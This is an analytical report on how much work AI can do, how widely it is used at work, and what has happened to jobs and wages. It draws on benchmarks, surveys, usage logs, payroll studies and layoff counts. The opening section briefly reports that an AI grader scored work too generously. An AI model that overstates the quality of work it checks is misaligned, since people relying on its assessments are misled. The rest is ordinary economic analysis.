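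The formula underestimates success when someone catches the errors. Suppose a checker spots four out of five mistakes and the system fixes them. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. People routinely work this way, and agents increasingly do too. The AI critic improved results on the RLI, but the AI grader scored work too generously, which suggests that such checks miss a lot.

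The same arithmetic shows how much METR's headline figure depends on the required reliability. Suppose a model with a 27-hour horizon is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. It then has about a 97.5% chance of getting through any one hour, because 0.975²⁷ is about 0.5. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of nearly nine hours, 95% on tasks of two hours, and 99% on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR fits a different curve, so these figures are illustrations, not its estimates.

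The difference is just as large in the MIT data. In late 2025, the best models succeeded on over 70% of tasks lasting an hour and a half, but they reached 80% only on tasks of five minutes or less.

Anyone who claims that AI can do some fraction of work has to state how often it must succeed and at what quality. The models in the MIT study could do 60% of the tasks if a barely acceptable answer was enough, but 27% if the answer had to be better than an average worker's.

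A firm also has to check which attempts succeeded. Suppose it gives AI 100 projects that would each take a freelancer 11.5 hours, and an employee needs an hour to check each result. If 16 results are good enough, the firm saves 184 hours of work but uses 100 on checking, a net saving of 84 hours, or 7% of the 1,150 hours the projects would take. If 85 are good enough, the net saving is 76%. At low success rates, checking uses up much of the saving, unless the rejected attempts are useful as drafts.

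### How quickly the figures go out of date

United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported the first RLI results under a heading that said AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work. That was accurate in October 2025, but nine months later the best agent's failure rate was 84%, and still quoting 97% made AI look much weaker than it was.

A result is only as current as the models tested, which can be released long before the result is published. Mertens and colleagues published in 2026, but the newest models they tested date from the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, and GPT-6 Astra more than doubled that, so a percentage is hard to interpret without the model's release date.

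Trends don't solve the problem, because projections depend heavily on the assumed curve. The best RLI score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. If it kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would reach 80% around September 2029. If it followed the S-shaped curve that Mertens and colleagues used for their projection, it would reach 80% around July 2027. Neither date is a good forecast, since some of the rise came from larger budgets and a better set-up, and those gains may not be repeated.

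### What sceptics and optimists can say

A sceptic can point out that the score is lowest on the test that most resembles paid work. Fable 5 had a day, $150 and a full set of professional software for each project, but clients would have rejected five out of six. The high scores come from tasks that somebody has already simplified into a clear question. Where METR left success open to judgement, its staff couldn't use any of the tests that AI had designed. Real jobs also include dealing with clients and living with the consequences of mistakes, which none of these tests cover. If those are the hard parts, AI could score 95% on everything in the table and still be able to do only a modest share of most jobs.

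An optimist can reply that the RLI counts only complete success, so it misses most of the ways AI saves labour. An agent that did four-fifths of every project and left a person to finish would score zero, although that is almost exactly the split in the 80/20 claim. In the MIT test, AI already produces usable answers to most short text tasks, which fill much of an office worker's day. Models have also improved on every one of these tests, despite the tests' different designers and definitions of success. People make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary employee.

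The optimist's point about partial work is strong, and it means 15.8% is too low an estimate of the labour AI could save on these projects. But it doesn't show that the right number is 80%, because the graders didn't measure how long a person would need to finish the failed projects. Repairing a fake 3D model could take longer than starting again. The sceptic's point about what the tests leave out is stronger. Even a score of 100% on the RLI wouldn't show how well AI deals with a difficult client, because the researchers excluded that work.

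## How much AI is used at work, and whether it replaces or assists

Adoption is the share of task instances in which people use AI, and nobody measures it directly. Firms and workers report in surveys whether they use AI at all, and AI companies count conversations. The share of work done with AI is much smaller than these numbers, which people often quote as if they measured it.

### Firms and workers that use AI

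The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17–20% said yes, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share rose from 17.7% in January to 21.7% in July, according to a WeWork analysis of the same data, which appears in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

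Older figures from this survey aren't comparable with newer ones. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out a bakery that used a chatbot to write its adverts. It now asks about any business function. The think tank EIG puts AI use at 10% of firms under the old wording in September 2025 and 17.3% under the new one in November, so most of the rise in a chart that joins the two series comes from the changed question.

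Other surveys from late 2025 gave much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares two of them with the Census survey. The table adds an employment-weighted Census figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

| What the survey counts | Who answers | Share | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | businesses (Census) | 18% | December 2025 |
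| Workers at firms that use AI | businesses (Census) | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | workers | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers at firms that use language models | senior executives | 54% | November 2025 |
| Workers at firms that use AI | senior executives | 78% | November 2025 |

Allen thinks the surveys' results differ mainly because they sample different groups and count different things. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with at least 250 employ 56% of workers, and large firms use AI more. According to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest reported using it in August 2026.

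Firm size can't explain the whole gap, though. Weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between 18% and 78%. Executives may feel pressure to report that their company uses AI, while people who fill in the Census form may count only substantial use.

The Census respondents probably also miss much of their staff's AI use. Firms employing 41% of the workforce reported that their workers used AI for their tasks, while the survey of workers found that 41% of all workers used it. Both figures could be right only if practically everyone at those firms used AI.

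### From users to hours

A firm counts as an AI user even if only one marketing employee uses it to draft slogans. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of AI-using firms used it in three or fewer business functions. Among workers, 41% used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 12% used it daily.

The best evidence on tasks comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The paper's national US survey showed each worker up to ten of the most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers used it for their jobs, but fewer than 3% of tasks had a usage rate above half. The highest rates were 61%, for reading documents for technical information and for preparing research reports. If we take the midpoint of each band in the results, workers regularly used AI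 for about 20% of the tasks they did.

That 20% still isn't a share of work, because someone who uses AI for a task may use it only some of the times they do the task, and only for part of it each time. Marginal Revolution's *AI-assisted time saved at work so far* (2025) quotes an estimate that generative AI assisted with 1–5% of all US work hours and saved time equal to 1.4% of all work hours. The share of workers who use it has since grown by almost half, from 31% in November 2024 to 45% in May 2026, while the average user's weekly hours with AI at work have stayed flat. On those trends, the share of work hours assisted by AI would now be roughly 1.5–7%.

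*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports that 52% of workers in South Korea use generative AI at work and that it cuts working time by 3.8%. The workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job, so saving time doesn't necessarily lead to fewer workers or more output.

Hours spent with AI are also becoming a worse guide to how much work AI does, because an agent can work while its user does something else. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents worked six times as many hours as its employees in August 2026. Few other companies are likely to be close to that. But in a July 2026 survey of 1,106 American workers by Epoch AI, one in five said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was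 analysing data, at 7%. These tasks have moved from people to AI, although those people may have plenty of other work.

### What usage logs record

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2026) analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and separated what users wanted to do from what the AI did. Users mostly wanted to gather information and write, while the AI mostly provided information, wrote, taught and advised. If someone asks a chatbot how to fix a printer, the person does the repair and the AI does the work of a trainer, so the conversation can count towards either the repairer's occupation or the trainer's.

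In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat app and its API, which developers use to connect Claude to their own software. About 35% of the chat conversations were about computing and mathematical tasks. Anthropic also calculated that in 49% of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the occupation's tasks. A task counts if it appears often enough in the logs, even if few people in the occupation use Claude for it.

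Bick and colleagues found a flaw in all such logs. The software that sorts conversations into tasks usually doesn't know the user's job, so a lawyer's request to polish a contract may be classified as "Edit written materials or documents". That task accounts for more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list it. When Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, the correlation between the task rankings of any two of the four sources was below 0.4.

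### Observed exposure

Two economists at Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, used the Claude logs to give each occupation a score, which they call observed exposure. They calculate it in three steps.

1. As explained earlier, a task scores zero unless it has a 2023 exposure rating of at least 0.5 and at least 100 recorded uses. The uses must be work-related.
2. Any other task scores 0.5 + 0.5*a*, where *a* is the share of its use that looks automated. A task that people always do with Claude's help scores 0.5, and one they hand over completely scores 1.
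3. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the estimated time that each task takes.

Suppose an insurance adjuster spends 30% of her time writing letters and 20% summarising claims. For letters, three-quarters of Claude use is automated and the rest is assistance. For summaries, all of it is assistance. Her other tasks appear too rarely in the logs to count. Automated use counts in full and assistance counts half, so her occupation scores 0.3 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 36%.

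*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) reports an average AI use score of 8% across occupations. Computer programmers score 75% and data entry keyers 67%, while 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero. Computing and mathematical occupations together score 33%, compared with 94% on the 2023 ratings of what language models could speed up.

These scores are often far above the share of work that AI does. The threshold is 100 uses out of about 4 million, or 0.0025% of the traffic. If a few hundred adjusters use Claude to write letters, that task counts in full for every adjuster in the country. The 75% score for programmers therefore doesn't mean that Claude writes three-quarters of their code.

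The scores can also be too low because they leave out use of other companies' AI. Claude's users also differ from the wider workforce. About 30% of respondents to Anthropic's user survey had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Steele and Cruz built a rival measure that adds ChatGPT data because people use ChatGPT and Claude differently.

Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they found tentative signs that employers had slowed hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations.

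### Automation and augmentation in practice

The *a* in that formula depends on how Anthropic labels conversations. A classifier sorts each one into one of five patterns. Two count as automation. In the "directive" pattern, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and in the "feedback loop" pattern, the user sends the result back for changes. The other three count as augmentation. In these, the user works through a task with Claude, learns from it or has it check something.

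In Anthropic's September 2025 report, 77% of business use through the API was automated, compared with about 50% of use in the chat app. In its next report, in January 2026, just over half of chat use was augmentation. In February 2026 the automated share of API use "decreased sharply", so the widely quoted figure of three-quarters is probably out of date. Some of the fall may be due to the growth of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which now accounts for much more of the API traffic and splits each job into many small requests that the classifier labels separately.

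The automation and augmentation labels describe how people talk to Claude, which is a poor guide to whether it replaces anyone. A lawyer's request for a contract summary counts as automation even if she checks the summary line by line and then advises her client. A manager's afternoon of building a spreadsheet with Claude counts as augmentation even if the manager then no longer needs an assistant to prepare the figures. Many conversations are also unrelated to jobs. In February 2026, 42% of chat app conversations were personal and 12% were coursework.

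The choice of product also affects whether AI use is labeled as replacing or assisting people. Anthropic's June 2026 report found that the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. People who hand over a whole job still usually decide what the job is. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 coding sessions, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. Usage logs don't show whether anyone used to be paid for the work or whether it would otherwise have gone undone.

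Using a Census Bureau survey of firms, Bonney and colleagues report that AI led to job cuts at only 2% of firms and that 66% of users rely on AI solely to augment tasks. According to TechInformed, the 66% covers only firms that reported some effect on workers' tasks. About half of AI-using firms (51.5%) chose "none of the above" when asked about such effects, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. So only about a third of AI-using firms said that AI purely assists their workers.

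### Why people use AI for less than it can do

Some tasks require a person to be physically present. In Bick and colleagues' survey, no workers used generative AI to collect specimens from patients, drive to a work site or tell diners about the menu. The exposure ratings mostly account for this need, so it explains little of the gap between what AI is rated able to do and what workers use it for.

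Legal responsibility explains more. The 2023 raters judged that a language model could halve the time it takes to authorise drug refills, but Anthropic hadn't seen anyone use Claude for it. A pharmacist who gets a refill wrong may harm a patient and lose her licence, but the software company won't lose anything comparable. Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative occupations use AI much less than their exposure scores predict, and suggest that privacy rules, compliance rules and workers' modest technical skills limit their use. Only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks use generative AI at work, among the lowest rates of any occupation. Workers in occupations that use AI more than predicted tend to have a lot of autonomy.

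The more work AI produces, the more time people need to check it. According to Wilmers and colleagues, even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. If the agents wrote twice as much, reading it would fill the week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in the company's Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Employees have built tools to monitor the agents so that they don't have to read everything.

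Integration costs money before it saves any, as the earlier estimates for computer vision showed. An AI that drafts replies to insurance claims needs access to the claims system, and somebody has to decide which records it may see and change. Firms must then reorganise jobs around it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved changing roles and workplaces, which takes longer than buying a subscription.

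Better models would need less checking because they would make fewer mistakes, and less integration if they could operate ordinary office software, but they wouldn't change who is liable for a wrong prescription.

### Decades or years

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy. In their view, AI methods can improve quickly, but their use spreads only as fast as people, firms and institutions can change, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite electricity as one precedent. Factories gained little from it for almost forty years after Edison opened his first power station, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around electric power.

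People usually reply that generative AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies did. According to Anthropic's September 2025 report, AI reached a level of use in about two years that took the internet about five.

This comparison is accurate, but it is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already objected that it ignores how little many people use AI and how cheap it is to start. A worker who wanted a personal computer in 1985 had to get her employer to buy one, while a worker in 2023 could open a chatbot on a computer she already had. Their argument is about the later stage, when firms reorganise, and most of the survey evidence on that stage supports it. Few firms use AI in more than three functions. At the pace of early 2026, it would take more than seven years for 80% of firms to use it in even one, though adoption seldom grows at a constant pace.

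Some evidence suggests that use could deepen faster than this. Bick and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI use it for more of their tasks, as we'd expect if most of the effort of learning to use it comes early on. The flat average of weekly hours may hide this if new users use it for only an hour or two a week, pulling the average down even as earlier users do more. New firms can build their work around AI from the start instead of reorganising later, and Allen cites research showing that younger firms are active users.

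The pace of adoption will probably differ widely between industries. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% already report using AI. These industries do much of their work on computers, and few of their mistakes injure anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's timeline of decades is more plausible for hospitals than for software companies, because the law and patient safety limit what hospitals may hand over to AI.

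## What has happened to jobs and wages so far

Workers use AI for only a small share of their hours, so any effect on jobs should still be small. The American figures for late 2026 are consistent with that. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, but hiring was weak. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employment fell by 6,000 that month, when analysts had expected it to rise by about 90,000. The labour force shrank by a million over the year, so unemployment stayed low partly because fewer people were looking for work. Hourly wages rose 3% while prices rose 3.7%.

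If AI were letting firms produce much more with fewer people, output per hour should be growing faster. Its year-on-year growth was 2.1% in the third quarter, at the low end of the range for the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). But labour's share of income has fallen, as people who expect mass displacement would predict. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

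All these figures have likely causes besides AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Labour's share falls whenever real pay grows more slowly than output per hour, and inflation can cause that even if no machine replaces anyone. Spending on AI is also adding jobs for now, and it helped manufacturers add 13,000 in November. Economists disagree about whether the November report was bad. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called it "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

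The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, regularly checks whether employment has changed more where people use AI more. Its October 2026 analysis found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations hadn't clearly shifted with AI's arrival either. This is good evidence against a large economy-wide effect, but a big change in a small group can be missed in national totals.

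### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the best-known evidence of such a change in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the payroll company ADP. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the records continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by the 2023 exposure ratings and follow employment in each group by age.

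Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have 110 young workers for every 89 they have now, a gap of 19%. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no such gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

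The 19% shortfall amounts to only about 1% of all jobs in the sample. The two most exposed groups held 57% of the jobs of 22- to 25-year-olds in 2022, so the missing jobs equal 0.57 × (1.10 − 0.89), or about 12%, of that age group's original employment, and the age group is less than a tenth of the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, and in the most exposed group by 4%.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, and young workers already in exposed occupations were no likelier than before to leave or lose their jobs. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) also found that young workers were no likelier to leave exposed occupations, but that fewer were entering them from unemployment or from outside the labour force. Someone who was never hired isn't counted as a laid-off programmer, and may not be counted as unemployed if she takes a job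 in a shop or goes back to college.

That may be why Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found so little effect. Using the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, they found that unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 was not significantly higher than in earlier summers. Nor had it risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who say they want a job but aren't looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate without changing the result. The survey includes few recent graduates in any one summer, so it could miss a modest rise.

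The main weakness of the payroll study is that ADP's clients aren't typical employers. They are larger than average, with too many manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against a big national survey for 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the survey, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points), but in education, health and public administration, young people's employment in the survey grew faster in exposed jobs. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which may explain part of the difference.

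In another national survey, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell about 12% relative to young people in other jobs and to older workers. But the number of young people in exposed jobs barely changed. A relative fall can come entirely from growth in other groups, and about half of the 21-point divergence in the payroll data came from such growth.

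### Firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't

Employment in exposed occupations could have fallen for reasons other than AI. If AI caused the fall, it should be larger at firms that use AI. ADP removes client names from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't test this directly. They compared states instead and found the sharpest decline for young workers in the states that use Anthropic's Claude most (about 19% in the most exposed group). Those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

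Denmark allows a much better test because its statistics office can link survey answers to each person's monthly pay and hours. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations with high exposure, including software developers, customer support staff, accountants, journalists and teachers. They then compared how pay and hours had changed since November 2022 for workers who used chatbots and for similar workers in the same occupation who didn't.

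Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot use had close to zero effect on workers' earnings and hours, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. They found the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use did earn about 9% more than non-users, but that gap existed before chatbots did and hadn't grown.

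Early-career employment had fallen in several of these Danish occupations, as in the US, but it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. About 43% of workplaces encouraged it, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a loss of more than about a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of employment at those workplaces. They multiply the two to get a maximum overall loss of 0.14 points. The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so chatbot adoption could account for at most about a quarter of it.

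About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI policies had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% at other workplaces. Users were also more likely to have moved to a new occupation. Those who moved saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' did, but there were too few of them to raise average earnings.

This study has the strongest design so far, but its data end in December 2024. The tools were chatbots that helped with parts of a job, and agents that finish whole tasks came later. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a much weaker kind of adoption than handing the work to a machine. And the comparison can't detect an effect that hits both kinds of firm equally. If employers throughout an industry stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work, adopters and non-adopters would look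 the same. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects are small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings. That is reassuring about people who have jobs, but it is weaker evidence about people who weren't hired.

### Pay

Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, theorizes instead that AI is holding down wages without changing the number of jobs. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports this as a possible reason why workers resist the technology. The theory is plausible, since computers had a similar effect on inventory clerks.

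The payroll data only weakly support the idea that AI is holding down pay. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI at all ages, but the differences were small compared with the gap in young people's employment. Starting pay for young recruits was not obviously related to exposure, and for older recruits it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Base pay also leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are a large part of income in many of the most exposed jobs and the easiest part for an employer to cut.

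Freelancers' pay can fall quickly, so a wage effect should appear among them first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study which found that, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on an online freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. So writers were getting fewer jobs and earning about 3% less for each. The effect on pay is real but small, and the evidence comes from one platform in early 2023.

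### Call centres, translators and software developers

Displacement should appear first in occupations where AI already does the core of the work, and it may have begun in call centres. Revelio Labs (2026) reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries, around the time AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave call centre jobs find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

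That is a decline of just under 2% a year. At that worldwide pace, a 40% loss would take about 25 years, whereas BCG's method implies that AI could eliminate more than 40% of American call centre jobs in five years or somewhat longer. In the Philippines, one of the industry's main locations, the trade association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026). Both figures could be right, since firms may still be moving work from rich countries to cheaper ones even as the total shrinks. But Revelio relies heavily on people's online profiles, which many call centre workers don't have. The association has a reason to report growth, and its figure includes other outsourced office work.

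For translators, the evidence comes mainly from freelance platforms. Demand for freelance work in skills that AI can replace, such as translation and writing, fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Freelance clients buy one job at a time and can switch to AI immediately, while translators employed by courts or hospitals are better protected. AI has therefore probably affected freelancers sooner and faster than the profession as a whole.

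Software developers use AI more than almost anyone, but the evidence on their jobs and pay is confusing. American payroll data show fewer young developers, yet for a time the pay of those who remained grew faster than older developers' pay. Firms may have stopped hiring their lowest-paid juniors, which would raise the average pay of young developers. Early-career software jobs also declined in Denmark, but no more at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at others. From 2022, American firms also had a tax reason to hire fewer developers, because they could no longer immediately deduct the cost of developing software.

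The wider gap for young workers is almost the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms, so it doesn't depend on software developers.

### Other explanations for the gap

The economy had other shocks at about the same time as ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months earlier. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. More people were working from home, which may make employers less willing to train beginners, and many young graduates had spent part of their education in lockdown.

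*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, or about 4.5%, than it would have if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the shortfall, and these causes are hard to separate from any effect of AI. The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued.

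Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to control for some of the other possible causes. They compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, then repeated the comparison among occupations that were alike in some other respect.

| What the comparison allows for | Change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed relative to least | Clearly different from zero? |
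|---|---|---|
| nothing | −18 points | yes |
| sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | yes |
| remote work | −15 points | yes |
| share of workers with a degree | −9 points | borderline |
| all three | −8 points | no |

Interest rates make no difference in this table, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

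Allowing for education changes the estimate most, and nobody knows how to interpret that. If graduates' jobs are suffering for some reason unrelated to AI, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But AI is best at knowledge that people learn from books, so jobs that need a degree may be suffering because of AI. In that case, allowing for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so there are few good comparisons to settle the question.

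Researchers also disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that controlling for remote work greatly weakens the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to payroll data and found that the link remained. Fairlie and Wu found some relationship between graduate unemployment in 2026 and how easily people can do an occupation's work from home.

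Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic boom, between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the gap was back to normal in late 2022. The remaining 17 came afterward, so a return to normal doesn't explain them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure indices, and with each one, young people's employment fell by 10–13% in the most exposed group and grew in the least exposed groups. But Rai found that such indices largely measure how cognitive an occupation's work is, so anything that hurts beginners in office work will look like an effect of AI whichever index is used.

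The most specific evidence that AI is a cause is that young people's employment has fallen most in jobs where people use Claude to do tasks outright, with no such decline where they mostly use it for help. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce this difference. But the usage labels are a poor guide to whether AI replaces anyone, so this is suggestive at best. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and say they don't establish a cause. AI probably explains some of the gap, but any precise share would be a guess.

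### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers' own explanations for job cuts look like a more direct source. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026), and attributed 28% of them to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which is 21% of all cuts and 160% more than a year earlier (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026, a Chinese summary of the same figures).

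The yearly total of job cuts attributed to AI equals fewer than one in a thousand American jobs. It grew even though total announced cuts were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025. These figures imply that AI's share of announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%, while cuts for all other reasons halved. Some employers may have started to cite AI for cuts they would have made anyway. An executive may prefer to tell investors that the company is modernising rather than that sales are poor.

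The monthly numbers are also erratic. The November count of job cuts attributed to AI was more than 16 times October's, a jump too large for one month's progress in AI to explain. A few large companies' announcements probably drive the monthly totals, and some of their plans take years. Procter & Gamble, for instance, expects automation to shrink its supply-chain staff by 20–30% by 2030. Challenger and the labour data firm Lightcast sensibly say that a company's plan should name the work that AI changes (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

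The count can also be too low because it includes only announced layoffs, while most of the evidence so far points to firms hiring fewer people. Irwin and Brown report that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed.

### What these data can test

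The effects so far are about as small as we would expect from the amount of work AI does. The estimates of time saved suggest that AI now saves about 2% of American working hours. If employers had cut one hour of paid work for every hour saved, they would have cut about 3.3 million jobs since November 2022, or 68,000 a month. Analysts' forecasts for November's job figure alone were off by 96,000. Even losses of that size would therefore be hard to see in the national totals, and actual losses are surely smaller, because most workers seem to use the saved time for something else.

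Weak effects so far therefore neither refute nor support a forecast about 2030. They can't test Khosla's claim, which is about what AI will be able to do. Amodei's forecast can be proved wrong, because he predicted that AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% by May 2030. The gap for young workers widened by four points in the 11 months to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach about 36% by his deadline. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would have to widen almost twice as fast to reach half. Unemployment would have to rise by at least six points in three and a half years.

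Acemoglu's forecast is harder to confirm. He expects AI to add about 0.06 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is far too little to detect because measured growth often changes by more than that from one quarter to the next. Several years of 4% growth would be strong evidence against his forecast, but several years of 2% growth would fit both his forecast and the view that large gains come only after firms reorganise.

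The evidence of displacement would be stronger if the gap spread to workers in their thirties and forties, whose employment in exposed occupations is still growing. It would also be stronger if more people in those occupations lost their jobs, rather than failing to get hired, while the rest of the economy was healthy. If AI came to do a quarter or more of the work in call centres or software firms and employment there held up, that would strongly support the view that demand and new tasks protect workers. This hasn't been tested yet, because until recently AI did too little of the work.

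Repeating the Danish study with data from 2026 would help most. American researchers don't have monthly records of the whole workforce by age and occupation, or records of which firms use AI. Denmark's statistics office already has the payroll records and could find out which firms use AI with another survey.

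## From a share of work to a number of jobs: scenarios and forecasts

AI does too little work so far for economists to observe how a much larger share would affect employment, so they model it. The simplest assumption is that jobs disappear in proportion to the work AI does, so if AI did 30% of American work, 30% of workers, or about 49 million people, would lose their jobs. In the model that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026, the same 30% leads to about 22 million fewer cognitive jobs in 2030 and about 14 million more unemployed people. Depending only on how fast wages adjust, the model's estimate of lost cognitive jobs ranges from about 1 million to 29 million.

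### What the model needs to know

The model covers the US until 2030 and divides workers into those in cognitive occupations and everyone else. AI affects only the first group's tasks. Each scenario has six inputs. The main three are AI adoption (counted only among tasks that AI can help with), the share of AI's work that is automation, and the number of new tasks per automated task.

- Reach is the share of all paid work in tasks that AI can do or speed up.
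- The gain is how much cheaper AI makes each instance.
- Ease of switching is how readily an unemployed office worker can find a job in the other group.

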